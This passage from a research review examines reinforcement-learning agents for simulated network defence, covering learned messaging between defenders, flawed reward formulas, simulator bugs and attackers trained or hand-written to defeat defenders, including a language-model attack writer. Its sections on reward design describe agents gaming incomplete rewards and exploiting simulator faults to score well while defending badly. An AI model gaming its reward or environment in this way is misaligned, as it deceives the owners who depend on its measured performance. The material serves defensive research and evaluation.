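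4. When the teammate acts, training compares the value it predicted with what followed. The error is used to correct the teammate's network and, through the message, the sender's network.
5. After training, the message is cut to a single bit, 1 if $m$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

The fourth step is an application of the chain rule. If $E_2$ is the receiver's error and $\theta_1$ stands for the sender's weights, then

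$$\frac{\partial E_2}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial E_2}{\partial \hat m}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat m}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_1}.$$

This needs a continuous message. If the sender transmitted bits during training, a small change in $m$ would usually leave the bit unchanged. The middle term would then be zero, and no correction would reach the sender. However, a continuous message means the receiver trains on finer messages than it will get in use. Values of 0.2 and 2 for $m$ arrive as about 0.55 and 0.88 during training, but both become 1 afterwards.

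### What one bit achieved

The basic network had a user subnet, where the scripted attacker starts, and an operational subnet with the server it tries to disrupt. One defender guarded each subnet. Contractor and his co-authors compared DIAL with QMix, which combines the agents' separate action values into a team value during training. They describe their agents as outperforming agents that require global state information, but QMix uses the global state only in training. After training, each QMix agent sees only its own subnet and cannot send messages.

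The thesis has results for a version of DIAL without messages as well. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Test | DIAL | DIAL without messages | QMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of exploits detected | −4.9 | −5.3 | −4.2 |
| 50% of exploits detected | −8.2 | −9.1 | −7.3 |
| 50%, and a message unlocks Analyse | −6.4 | −9.5 | −7.1 |
| The same, with Block available | −3.6 | −16.9 | −7.8 |
| With Block and one ordinary user | −18.4 | Not tested | −32.7 |
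| With Block and a third subnet | −26.4 | Not tested | −43.4 |
| With Block, and only half of port scans detected | −68.7 | Not tested | −9.6 |

In the first two tests, the agents used the bit early in training to warn of port scans, in which the attacker looks for services to exploit. Later, they no longer used it consistently. According to Contractor, the agents' memory let them learn when the scripted attacker would act, which made the warnings unnecessary.

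He then changed the rules so that an agent could use Remove and Restore only after detecting a threat, and Analyse only after detecting a threat or receiving a message. Under these rules, the agents learned a sensible routine. When the operational agent saw a port scan, it sent a 1 and blocked traffic from the user subnet. The user agent then analysed its machines, found the attacker's hidden foothold and restored the machine. Extra message bits did not improve the results.

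The agents learned when to send the bit and how to respond to it, but the rules had already set part of its meaning by making it permission to analyse. The QMix agents, which had no messages, could use Analyse at any time. The two teams being compared therefore had different rules as well as different algorithms.

The table's last row, reported only in the thesis, is the most important for safety. The operational agent saw every port scan in the other tests but only half of them in this one, and DIAL's average fell to −68.7, with a standard deviation of 22.4. That loss is equivalent to the attacker holding the operational server for about seven of the episode's 30 steps. QMix, which hardly depended on port scans, scored −9.6. Messages improved the defence only when the evidence behind them was reliable, which it often is not on a real network.

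### Agents with different abilities

The DIAL agents could all take the same kinds of action. In *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah (2026) applied a newer algorithm, CommFormer, to a team that included a specialist.

CommFormer learns which agents should be connected as well as what they should send. It treats the team as a graph, in which each agent is a node and each link carries information one way. A setting $S$ limits the number of active links to $S \times N^2$ for $N$ agents. With five agents and $S = 0.4$, that is 10 of 25, counting each agent's link to itself. The information then passes through a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. In simplified form, agent $i$ gives the information from agent $j$ the weight

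$$w_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}\, e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l M_{il}\, e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}.$$

$M_{ij}$ is 1 if there is a link from $j$ to $i$ and 0 otherwise. The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned descriptions of what $i$ needs and what $j$ can provide. Finally, the network chooses the agents' actions one after another, and each choice becomes an input to the next.

Popa and colleagues tried it in three settings:

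- **Two similar agents.** CommFormer came close to its best policy nearly four times faster than DIAL. Its mean reward over the whole of training was −6.54, compared with −7.9 for DIAL.
- **Two subnet agents and a firewall agent.** Only the firewall agent could block traffic, and it could see only which subnets were blocked. In the logs, a subnet agent detected a scan and alerted the firewall agent, which blocked the subnet. The mean reward was −9.18.
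- **One agent for each machine, plus the firewall agent.** Some agents analysed and restored their machines entirely on the basis of information from others. Training became unstable, and the researchers had to change the reward and adjust the algorithm's settings.

The logs are fairly good evidence that information reached agents that could not have acted correctly without it. The evidence is weaker for the abstract's claim that agents with different abilities can outperform other algorithms. The only direct comparison involving DIAL was in the first setting, where the agents were alike. Averages over training also include early mistakes, so an algorithm that learns faster gets a better average even if its final policy is no better. Popa and colleagues describe the two algorithms' overall performance as comparable. Scores from the third setting are hard to compare with the others because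 the reward was different.

### Unreadable messages, false messages and missing teammates

An operator who asks why a defender cut off a subnet may find that the reason was a message from another agent. With DIAL, that message is a 1. Contractor worked out its meaning by reading sample games, and Popa and colleagues did something similar with their logs. So researchers have interpreted some learned messages after the event, in small networks with a known attacker, but they have not tested whether an operator could do it during an incident. CommFormer's messages should be harder to read, because they are lists of numbers whose effect depends on the weights the receiver gives them. Retraining could also change what the messages mean without visibly changing the score.

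Neither Contractor nor Popa and colleagues report a test in which messages were lost or forged. The DIAL design suggests that a lost message could be serious. If the attacker takes over a user machine undetected and then scans the operational subnet, but the warning never reaches the user agent, that agent has detected nothing, so the rules let it block traffic but not analyse, remove or restore. It also cannot tell that a message was lost, because a lost 1 looks the same as a 0. KEEP's second message bit avoids this confusion.

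The test with an ordinary user gives some idea of what false messages might do. That user occasionally scanned ports for harmless reasons. The scans prompted the operational agent to send warnings, and DIAL's score dropped from −3.6 to −18.4. Most of the loss came from unnecessary defensive actions, and the attacker still did not reach the operational subnet. An attacker who forged warnings could choose their timing, for example to keep the user agent busy during a real intrusion. Authenticating messages would stop an outsider from forging them, but it would not help if the attacker controlled the machine an agent runs on or deliberately set off real alerts.

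These studies also don't test what happens when a specialist fails. Contractor lists robustness among the advantages of teams, since other agents can take over from one that fails. That works only if the others have the necessary actions and have learned when to use them. In the team with a firewall agent, no other agent can block traffic. On the ship, both defenders can take every action, but one that had learned to contain machines and leave eradication to its partner might keep containing them after the partner failed. Those machines would stay out of service, and under the simulator's rules the team could not win. Randomly disabling one agent in some training episodes might prevent this, but it would probably reduce the efficiency that specialisation brings.

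Designers can also assign the roles themselves. Cheah, Stone and colleagues did this for a simulated convoy of military vehicles in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (2024). Each low-level agent controls one kind of defence, such as blocking a module's messages or resetting the navigation system, and a higher-level agent chooses between their proposals. They rejected a team of agents with equal authority partly because information from teammates would arrive one step late, and partly because the agents would have to train as a fixed set. In their design, engineers can reuse a low-level agent in another vehicle system without retraining it. If a low-level agent fails, engineers can also tell which defence is lost, but if a higher-level agent fails, every defence it coordinates would be affected.

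## Defenders that earn reward without defending well

Training moves a defender, alone or in a team, towards whatever earns more reward. If the reward formula leaves out something the network's owner cares about, a defender can score well and still defend badly. Some arithmetic with the CAGE Challenge 2 formula shows how.

### When a restoration pays for itself

In that formula, restoring a machine subtracts 1 from the reward, as much as leaving an ordinary machine under red's control for ten steps. Suppose red controls one user's workstation and would not spread further. With $n$ steps left in the episode, leaving the workstation infected subtracts $0.1n$, so in the last ten steps the best policy does not restore it.

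If the intrusion might spread, let $L$ be the expected further loss that a restoration would prevent. Restoring then pays if

$$0.1n + L > 1.$$

Five steps from the end, $L$ has to exceed 0.5, which is equivalent to a 5% chance of one impact, at 10 points.

Discounting makes restoration less attractive. The discounted loss from leaving the workstation alone is $0.1(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this loss takes eleven steps to exceed the restoration penalty of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it never reaches 1, so blue would have no reason to restore a workstation just to stop the loss from that machine, however long the episode. Red also keeps its first machine and can attack again from there. If red regained root access in two steps, one for an exploit and one for an escalation, blue would have taken a penalty of 1 to avoid a loss of about 0.2.

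Defending a real network has no fixed end, but Kiely and colleagues tested the competition's defenders in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, so the last ten steps made up a third of the shortest episodes. The winning defender placed relatively more decoys in short episodes and relied more on finding and removing the attacker in long ones, although this may only reflect how intrusions develop over time.

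Some owners might accept an infected workstation if the factory keeps running. But the formula has no term for stolen data, or for an intruder who is still in the network when the episode ends. It also counts only root access, so blue loses no reward when an intruder with limited access reads files.

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) object to other ratios in the formula. For example, losing the operational server carries the same penalty per step as losing any other server, although it puts red much closer to an impact. The defenders they trained on this formula restored machines about 86 times per 100-step episode, with 57 of those restorations on enterprise machines and only 16 on user machines. The ratios favour that pattern, even though red has to pass through the user machines to reach anything else.

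Three years earlier, the same researchers had tested how much the size of the penalties matters. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, multiplied the penalties of 1 and 10 by ten but kept the penalty for a user machine at 0.1. If the penalty for a restoration rose with the others, a restored user machine would have to stay clean for 100 steps, the whole episode, to offset it. Against Meander, the attacker that explores each subnet thoroughly, the average score on the original formula fell from −17.0 to −42.2. Dividing every penalty by ten, which leaves the ratios unchanged, gave a similar score of −43.7, so the changed ratios may not explain the first drop. Against B-line, neither change made much difference. A trained defender's performance therefore depends on the scale of the penalties as well as their ratios, so a designer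 who gets the ratios right can still end up with a poor defender.

### Omissions in the reward and faults in the simulator

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning. It distinguishes agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. The distinction matters in network defence because the remedies differ. A defender that leaves a workstation infected for the last ten steps has learned correctly from an incomplete reward, so its designers need to change the reward. If a defender relies on a decoy that works only because of a programming error, the designers need to repair the simulator and train the defender again.

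CybORG had several such errors. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, describe three groups of them in the version for CAGE Challenge 2:

- Some actions did not work as intended. The simulator confused one type of decoy with another, nothing could remove a Femitter decoy (a fake file-transfer service) from a machine, and some machines resisted exploits that should have worked on them.
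- Only certain types of exploit reliably triggered blue's penalty.
- On certain machines, blue's observations often failed to show that red had broken in.

A learning defender can adapt to any of these. For instance, if an exploit triggers no penalty, blue has little reason to respond to it. In that case the written formula is sound, but the program computes a different one. Similarly, CAGE 4 penalises restorations in a way that its rulebook's penalty tables omit.

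The Femitter fault may have influenced the competition. According to Kiely and colleagues, the winning defender concentrated on Femitter decoys, and the runner-up placed many of them against B-line. A decoy that nothing can remove would be unusually valuable, but nobody has tested whether the fault caused this preference.

In August 2022, a month after the competition closed, the organisers fixed two faults. One had made an exploit fail on two user machines. The other had made it appear at the start of an episode that red had already scanned every machine. The clearest figures on the effect of a repair come from a 2023 study in which Bates and colleagues retrained the winning defender in both the old and repaired versions. They reproduced its published results in the old version. In the repaired version, its average score over 100 steps against B-line fell from −13.76 to −15.99, about 16%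 worse, while its average against Meander hardly changed.

The drop does not prove that the original defender had exploited the faults, because Red could now exploit two machines that had been partly immune, which may have made the task harder. Running the old policy in the repaired simulator without retraining would have shown how much it depended on the faults. The study also raises the possibility that a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations had helped defenders in CAGE Challenge 1 partly by leading them to strategies that exploited bugs.

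Emerson and colleagues released a repaired CybORG and a much faster rewrite of the same task, MiniCAGE, but they report no scores for defenders retrained after the repairs. To check MiniCAGE, they ran six pairings of fixed defenders and attackers in both programs, for 500 episodes each, and the rewards agreed almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the two programs behave alike in ordinary play, but the test could miss a fault that a learning defender would find, because fixed defenders do not search for loopholes.

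### Rewarding only a clean network

One way to avoid bad ratios is to have fewer of them. A dense reward, such as the CAGE Challenge 2 formula, gives the agent feedback at nearly every step and for many kinds of event. A sparse reward responds to only one or two outcomes. In their 2026 study, Bates and colleagues compared five schemes:

- sparse positive: +1 for each step with no compromised machine
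- sparse negative: −1 for each step in which red controls every machine
- sparse positive-negative: both of these
- dense negative: −1 at each step for each compromised machine
- complex dense: the dense negative reward plus charges for blue's actions

The experiments used two simulators. In Yawning Titan, which is abstract, the network was a line of 2 to 50 machines. Red attacked in 90% of steps and always succeeded. In MiniCAGE, the attacker was B-line. The complex dense reward there was the standard formula, the sparse positive reward was given only when red had not got beyond its starting foothold in the user subnet, and the sparse negative reward was −1 for an impact on the operational server. In each setting, 25 defenders were trained and then tested for 1,000 episodes each.

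Scores under different rewards are not comparable, so the researchers counted compromised machines instead. For each step, they used the larger of the counts taken partway through and at the end. The partway count matters because the attacker usually moves first in these simulators, and the defender can clean up before the reward is calculated. In Yawning Titan, defenders with the sparse positive reward earned a perfect 100 points in 100 steps by cleaning up in time, although the attacker had briefly held a machine in 90% of those steps.

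The table shows the average number of compromised machines, the same figure for the worst 5% of results, and two counts of behaviour per 100-step episode. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over all network sizes and three orders of play (red first, blue first and random). All results come from PPO.

| Reward | Yawning Titan: average | Worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | Worst 5% | Impacts | Restorations |
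|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 66 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 75 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – | – | – |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 86 |

In Yawning Titan, the two schemes that reward a clean network were clearly better, both on average and in the worst cases. With 50 machines and red moving first, all 25 runs under each of these schemes found the best possible policy, and none of the dense-reward runs did. A random order of play was much harder for every scheme, and even the best one left an average of 18 of the 50 machines compromised.

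However, when red moves first, the best possible policy is to restore a machine at every step. The count of compromised machines does not penalise restorations, so a defence that constantly interrupts people's work can get the best result. In Yawning Titan with red moving first, the sparse positive defenders restored a machine 100 times per episode and the dense ones between 81 and 88 times. The abstract's description of the sparse policies as sparing with costly actions is therefore true of MiniCAGE but not of this setting.

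In MiniCAGE, whether sparse rewards gave safer policies depends on the measure. The sparse positive defenders had slightly fewer compromised machines on average and kept red mostly in the user subnet. Red gained root access to enterprise machines about 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 times under the standard formula. But the worst 5% of results were worse for the sparse positive defenders, and red disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. The positive-negative scheme, which was the best in Yawning Titan, allowed 2.56 of these disruptions per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard formula. The standard formula therefore produced the safer defender for a factory that depends on that server.

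Bates and colleagues suggest that the extra impacts may come from too little exploration in training, which better settings could fix. They also suggest that the standard formula may favour sacrificing enterprise machines to keep the red agent stuck near its target, a strategy they consider untenable on a real network.

The defenders trained on the standard formula were also far from the best it can produce. They averaged −0.99 per step on it, or about −99 over 100 steps, while the retrained competition winner averaged −16 against the same attacker. The 2026 study shows that a sparse reward can produce better defenders than a dense one under default training settings, but not that a defender trained on a sparse reward would beat a well-trained one with a dense reward.

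The Yawning Titan results raise a similar doubt. The dense negative reward subtracts 1 for each compromised machine, which is nearly what the evaluation counts, so a perfect learner would do about as well with it as with a sparse reward. Its poor results must therefore come mainly from difficulty in learning. Bates and colleagues shifted the rewards up or down by a constant and showed that positive numbers alone were not what helped. They also found that a shift could make learning highly ineffective until they separated PPO's policy updates from its critic updates. Dense penalties of up to 50 per step might have caused similar trouble, but they did not use the modified algorithm in the main comparison.

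Sparse positive rewards work here partly because each episode starts with a clean or almost clean network, so the defender receives the reward immediately and only has to keep earning it. The sparse negative reward, by contrast, provides a signal less often as the defender improves. Potential-based shaping could add guidance without changing the best policy, but Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build a suitable potential for a defender that sees only part of the network.

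### Changing priorities after training

An owner's priorities may also change after training. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, from the American software company Kitware, tests a way to adjust a trained defender without retraining it. The researchers added a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server to the CAGE Challenge 2 network and deliberately left all three out of the reward. Confidentiality depends on the database and authentication servers, integrity on the front-end and authentication servers, and availability on all three.

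Against an attacker that seeks out the three servers missing from the reward, a PPO defender scored −588 on the standard formula over 200 steps, compared with −3,199 for a defender that only monitored the network. Weighted damage to the three servers was 0.61 in both cases, so the trained defender protected them no better than the one that only monitored.

The remedy is to mix two policies. For each action, the researchers calculate how much it would help the chosen priority and measure the distance $d(a)$ between that result and the best attainable one. A second policy, $\pi_{\text{align}}$, chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-d(a)}$. If $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the trained policy and $o$ the current observation, the mixture is

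$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o).$$

An operator can choose any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the adaptive version, a fixed rule sets $\alpha$ to 1 when the defender observes an impact on a relevant server and to 0 otherwise.

The trade-off is a curve. When confidentiality was the priority on the 16-machine network, the results were:

| $\alpha$ | Steps with an aligned action | Damage | Score on the standard formula |
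|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.61 | −588 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.29 | −991 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.27 | −3,648 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 lowered the defender's score by about 400 points and halved the damage. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the score by another 2,657 points but barely reduced the damage further. With $\alpha = 1$, the defender scored lower than one that only monitored. The researchers place the knee of the curve, after which the score falls steeply, at $\alpha$ between 0.65 and 0.79, but they locate it by comparing the score with the share of aligned actions. Judged by damage, a value near 0.5 looks better in this case.

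The share of aligned actions is a weak measure because the formula nearly determines it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, about half the defender's actions come from the policy that favours aligned actions, so the share is about half on a network of any size. The study emphasises that this share stays stable from 16 to 61 machines, while it collapses for defenders trained with a changed reward, which adds a bonus for each action that helps the priority. Damage shows more. With availability as the priority and the same attacker, damage and score on the standard formula were:

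| Machines | Standard reward | Changed reward | Adaptive mixing | Monitoring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.61 / −588 | 0.01 / −1,146 | 0.08 / −1,842 | 0.61 / −3,199 |
| 31 | 0.60 / −1,054 | 0.02 / −2,513 | 0.08 / −5,353 | 0.59 / −5,483 |
| 46 | 0.59 / −2,102 | 0.48 / −2,974 | 0.08 / −11,206 | 0.56 / −8,343 |
| 61 | 0.61 / −2,358 | 0.61 / −2,938 | 0.08 / −17,074 | 0.63 / −9,248 |

Episodes lengthen from 200 to 500 steps as the network grows, so scores can be compared only within a row. The changed reward, with the largest bonus tested, did better on both measures at 16 and 31 machines, but at 61 machines it no longer protected the servers at all. The researchers suspect the bonus became too rare or diluted for the defender to learn from. Adaptive mixing still protected the servers, but at 46 and 61 machines the rest of the network did worse than with no active defence.

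The collapse is real for availability, but for confidentiality it is mostly a drop in the share of aligned actions. At 61 machines, only 6% of the changed-reward defender's actions counted as aligned, compared with 52% for adaptive mixing. Damage was almost the same, at 0.35 and 0.32, and the changed-reward defender scored slightly better.

Adaptive mixing has a clear advantage over a fixed $\alpha$ against an attacker that ignores the three servers. In that case, it scored almost as well as the unmodified defender on 16 machines and slightly better on 61. Its main weakness is that it reacts only after an impact, which it detects one step late. The researchers propose a rule that responds to earlier signs of compromise. They had to train a new base defender for each network size, so the method saves retraining when priorities change but not when the network grows.

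Mixing policies still requires somebody to write a correct score for each priority. In this study, restoring a compromised server counts towards availability, although the restoration takes the server out of service for a step. An owner who cares about uninterrupted service would need a different score.

### From one defender to five

The arithmetic of restorations also applies to a team of defenders, since agents that share a reward share its ratios, and a simulator fault can mislead all of them at once. The two remedies are less certain to work for a team because both were tested on a single defender.

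A sparse team reward, given only when the whole network is clean, could be too rare to learn from. If five agents each keep their own zone clean in 80% of steps, independently of one another, the whole network is clean in $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of steps. If each manages only 50%, as untrained agents might, this falls to about 3%, and an agent that keeps its own zone clean usually earns nothing because a teammate has failed. In CAGE 4, red permanently holds a machine in the contractor's network, so the team would never earn the reward unless the designers excluded that machine.

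The shared penalty is meant to remove each agent's incentive to block other zones' traffic, and rewarding each agent only for keeping its own zone clean would restore that incentive. A reward for clean machines also has no term for interrupted work, and adding one would bring back the problem of choosing the ratios between terms.

Mixing policies could disrupt coordination between agents. If five agents each use $\alpha = 0.5$ and draw independently, they all follow their trained policies in only one step out of 32 on average. An agent that trained with teammates who reliably block traffic would often find that they had left the connection open. The adaptive rule could also disrupt coordination, because the agent that observes an impact would change its behaviour while the others carried on. The agents could use a message to switch together, but the defence would then depend on that message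 arriving. Neither Bates and colleagues nor the Kitware researchers tested a team, so these are predictions based on how the methods work.

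## Defenders that meet an attacker trained to beat them

Even with a sound reward, a defender can fail against an attacker whose behaviour it did not encounter in training. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) describes an early example from work at the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency. In a simulated network of ten nodes, an attacker tried to steal valuable data. The defender saw counts of events for each machine, such as file transfers, web requests, failed connections and scans. It could isolate a machine or move it to another network, including a fake one built to trap intruders. The defender earned more for trapping the attacker than for isolating it, and was penalised for isolating or trapping a well-behaved machine.

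Against an attacker with known behaviour, defenders from the best training runs learned to let it steal fake data, although those from some other runs let it take the real data most of the time. When the researchers let the attacker mix in harmless-looking actions typical of an ordinary user, it stole the real data in most episodes. They call the damage to the defender's performance significant, but show it only in training curves and don't give a percentage. The attacker probably succeeded because the defender judged machines by their event counts, and the extra actions made the attacker's counts look more like a busy user's.

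The curves come from a defender that was learning against the deceptive attacker and still found no suitable policy, although the paper describes the failure as that of a defender trained on known behaviour. This is more worrying than the failure the paper describes, because training against the deception was not enough, at least for the one algorithm shown.

Molina-Markham and colleagues conclude that network defence is a collection of games whose rules are uncertain and may drift. They want researchers to train and test defenders on a probability distribution of networks, users and attackers, defined by programs that make random choices. The distribution needs limits, because nobody could learn or evaluate a policy against completely arbitrary behaviour.

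A game that starts by drawing hidden rules at random is still mathematically a single game, so their argument is really against testing under nearly fixed conditions. Somebody also has to choose the distribution the rules are drawn from, and a real attacker may behave in ways it doesn't cover.

Many published attacks on reinforcement learning agents assume that the attacker can edit the agent's observations directly. This is less realistic on a network, where the attacker would have to tamper with traffic and logs, which encryption can prevent. But an attacker can always influence what the defender sees by changing its own behaviour.

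Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, tested this idea in CybORG. She trained a defender, froze it, and used PPO to train an attacker against it. The attacker could not access the defender's neural network and could influence the defender only through its own moves. The defender had performed well against the simulator's scripted attackers, but the new attacker reduced its ability to protect the operational server by over 40%.

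### An attacker written by a language model

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, trained a language model to write attackers for CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel. Their system works in three stages:

1. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier simulated attack.
2. A planner reads the summary and proposes a strategy.
3. A coder turns the strategy into a Python program, which guides the attack for a whole episode.

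Each stage uses a language model, but only the planner learns. It has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The program changes how the simulator's scripted attacker chooses its targets and, in CAGE 4, its moves. The simulator's code still carries out each move, so the program can do only what the simulator allows, and it would not work on a real network. Masukawa and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to grow as simulators become more realistic, but they argue that publishing the method helps defenders more than keeping it secret.

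During training, the planner produces eight strategies from the same summary, and each resulting program plays an episode against the frozen defender. Its reward $r_i$ counts the attack's progress, minus penalties for failed moves, for code that does not run and for attempts to read hidden simulator data. The advantage of program $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

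If the eight rewards average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a program that earns 16 has an advantage of 1.5. Training then makes that program more likely, with the same clipping as in PPO. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), doesn't need a critic because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

The researchers trained a separate planner to attack each of the five defenders. They retrained KEEP from its published code and used released weights for the other CAGE 4 teams. The table gives the defenders' average scores.

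| Defender | Scripted attacker | Attacker trained with PPO | Untrained planner | Trident | Fall, scripted to Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 | 541% |
| Another H-MARL version | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 | 138% |
| Independent PPO | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 | 903% |
| Cyberwheel's defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 | 99% |

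The average fall for the four CAGE 4 teams was 628%. Some of the weakness was visible before the planner was trained, since programs from the untrained planner caused an average fall of 183%. The 183% figure excludes programs that failed to run, while Trident's results include them.

In CAGE 4, the ordinary PPO attacker trained for 4 million simulator steps, over three times as many as Trident, but did far less damage. Against the weaker H-MARL team, it did only a third as much damage as the scripted attacker that comes with the simulator, so anyone who relied on PPO to search for attacks would have wrongly concluded that this team was hard to exploit. The unsuccessful PPO search in BAE Systems' double-oracle results may likewise have missed a stronger attack.

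In Cyberwheel, by contrast, the PPO attacker did slightly better than Trident, so a language model was not needed to defeat that defender.

Trident doesn't find the worst case either. In a side experiment against H-MARL Expert, the researchers gave the coder only one attempt at each program, with no chance to repair errors. Training became much less stable, but one of the three runs pushed the defender down to −1,358, compared with −850 in the table.

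In CAGE 4, the trained attackers learned to concentrate on machines they already had access to. In Cyberwheel, they learned to give up on a machine after repeated failures, which helped them avoid decoys. Masukawa and colleagues call these behaviours autonomous discoveries, but the reward encouraged the second by penalising contact with decoys. Without that penalty, the attacker earned reward by repeatedly hitting decoys, and the defender's reward rose as well.

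### What a fall of 628% means

A score can't normally lose more than all of its value, so a fall above 100% looks like a mistake. It is possible here because CAGE 4 scores are negative. The calculation is

$$\text{fall} = \frac{S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}}}{|S_{\text{old}}|},$$

which for KEEP is $(-202 + 2084)/202 \approx 9.3$, or 930%. A negative score is simply a loss, and a fall of 100% means that the loss has doubled. At 628%, it is about 7.3 times as large.

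The Cyberwheel defender started with a positive score, so a fall of 100% means that its score reached zero, and the 101% fall against the PPO attacker means that it went slightly below. The two headline figures, 628% and 99%, are therefore not on the same scale, and they don't show that the CAGE 4 teams did six times worse.

Percentages also depend heavily on the starting score. Under Trident, the weaker H-MARL team lost 1,301 more points and H-MARL Expert lost 717 more, but the percentage increases are 138% and 541% because the weaker team was already losing so much. The published figure of 628% is the average of the four percentages. The four losses added together rise from 1,447 to 6,892 points, an increase of 376%. Both calculations show a severe loss, but the published one gives more weight to defenders that had small losses to begin with.

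Cyberwheel's defender earns reward when the attacker falls for a decoy, so an attacker that avoids decoys lowers the defender's score even if it does no extra damage. A 99% loss of reward therefore does not mean that the network has lost 99% of its protection.

The four CAGE 4 teams finished in the same order against Trident as against the scripted attacker. The usual test therefore ranked these defenders correctly but barely indicated how much they could lose.

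### A hand-written attacker

An attacker can cause this much damage without any learning. For their audit of CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker called Wrecker by hand, without training, search or a language model, using the kind of settings that Trident's planner controls. Wrecker has the same moves as the stock attacker, but it gains full control of machines faster, explores less and mostly returns to machines it already controls.

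| Defender | Stock attacker | Wrecker | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, released version | −187 | −1,116 | 496% |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 | 518% |

Both defenders lost about six times as much as before. H-MARL Expert scored almost the same as the −850 it got against Trident, which had trained specifically against it. The two research teams used different test software and random seeds, so the scores are only roughly comparable. KEEP did much worse against Trident than against Wrecker, but part of that difference could come from the retraining.

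Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against attackers partway between the stock attacker and the full Wrecker. With Wrecker's faster moves but the stock attacker's random choice of machine, KEEP scored −317. Adding a moderate preference for machines that red fully controls lowered the score to −773, and the full preference lowered it to −1,116. The faster moves therefore account for about 130 of the 928 lost points, and the preference for controlled machines accounts for the other 800 or so. KEEP's good score against the stock attacker depends on that attacker repeatedly leaving machines it has taken over.

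Wrecker exploits a defender that clears machines too slowly. This requires no deception, and Wrecker does nothing to disguise itself as an ordinary user.

Testing against more scripts might not have revealed the problem. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight other hand-written attackers from Trident's collection, most of which concentrate on part of the network. KEEP did better against seven of them than against the stock attacker, with scores from −99 to −166, and only slightly worse against the eighth, at −206. A researcher who tested robustness with those eight would have found KEEP stable. Variety helps only if some of the attackers are strong. This also matters for the idea of training against varied scripts instead of a learning attacker.

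### A weak defender or a harsher game

Any defender would probably lose more points to Wrecker than to the stock attacker. The blue team loses up to 10 points each time red stops a service, and an attacker that returns to the machines it controls can stop services more often before blue removes it. A defender could therefore make as many mistakes against Wrecker as against the stock attacker and still lose several times as many points.

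The best available evidence on how much of KEEP's loss to Wrecker was avoidable comes from a simple rule-based defender in the audit. This defender sees the true state of the network, including every machine that red holds, and restores each compromised machine at most once every thirty steps. It scored −275 against Wrecker. Even with perfect information, it lost more than KEEP loses to the stock attacker with ordinary alerts, which suggests that the game is harsher against Wrecker. But it lost only a quarter as much as KEEP did to Wrecker, so most of KEEP's loss was avoidable in principle.

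It is harder to say how much of KEEP's loss was avoidable in practice. The 841-point gap between KEEP and the rule-based defender reflects both KEEP's poor decisions and its missing information, and no real defender would have perfect information. H-MARL Expert is a more realistic comparison because it also works from alerts. It lost 273 fewer points than KEEP, so at least that much of KEEP's loss was avoidable without seeing the true state. Neither team had trained against Wrecker, so a better defender might lose even less.

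Two more experiments would help separate the explanations. One would run the rule-based defender with perfect information against the stock attacker, to show how much the defender's loss grows when Wrecker replaces that attacker. The other would train a defender against Wrecker from the beginning, to better estimate the lowest loss a learned policy can achieve. Neither the audit nor *TRIDENT* includes these comparisons. A percentage fall also does not measure exploitability, because exploitability excludes the loss that even an equilibrium defender would suffer.

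At the reported stage of training, Trident's CAGE 4 planner had used 2,400 episodes against the same frozen defender, which is more attempts than any network owner would allow a real intruder. An intruder might be able to practise on a copy instead, if the defender were a commercial product or its weights were public. Wrecker needed no practice, because its designers only changed a few probabilities, and the same attacker badly damaged two defenders with very different designs.

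### Whether retraining solves the problem

A natural next step is to train defenders against these stronger attackers too. Masukawa and colleagues hope their system will be used this way, with attackers and defenders improving in turn, but they did not retrain any of the five defenders and left that to future work.

Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker three times, with different random seeds, and compared the results with the original policy against the same attacker. The average gains were 25, 72 and 109 points. KEEP had lost 928 points when Wrecker replaced the stock attacker, so retraining recovered between 3% and 12% of the loss. Against a version of Wrecker with half the preference for controlled machines, one retrained policy scored 70 points higher than the original, while the other two scored 52 and 124 points lower.

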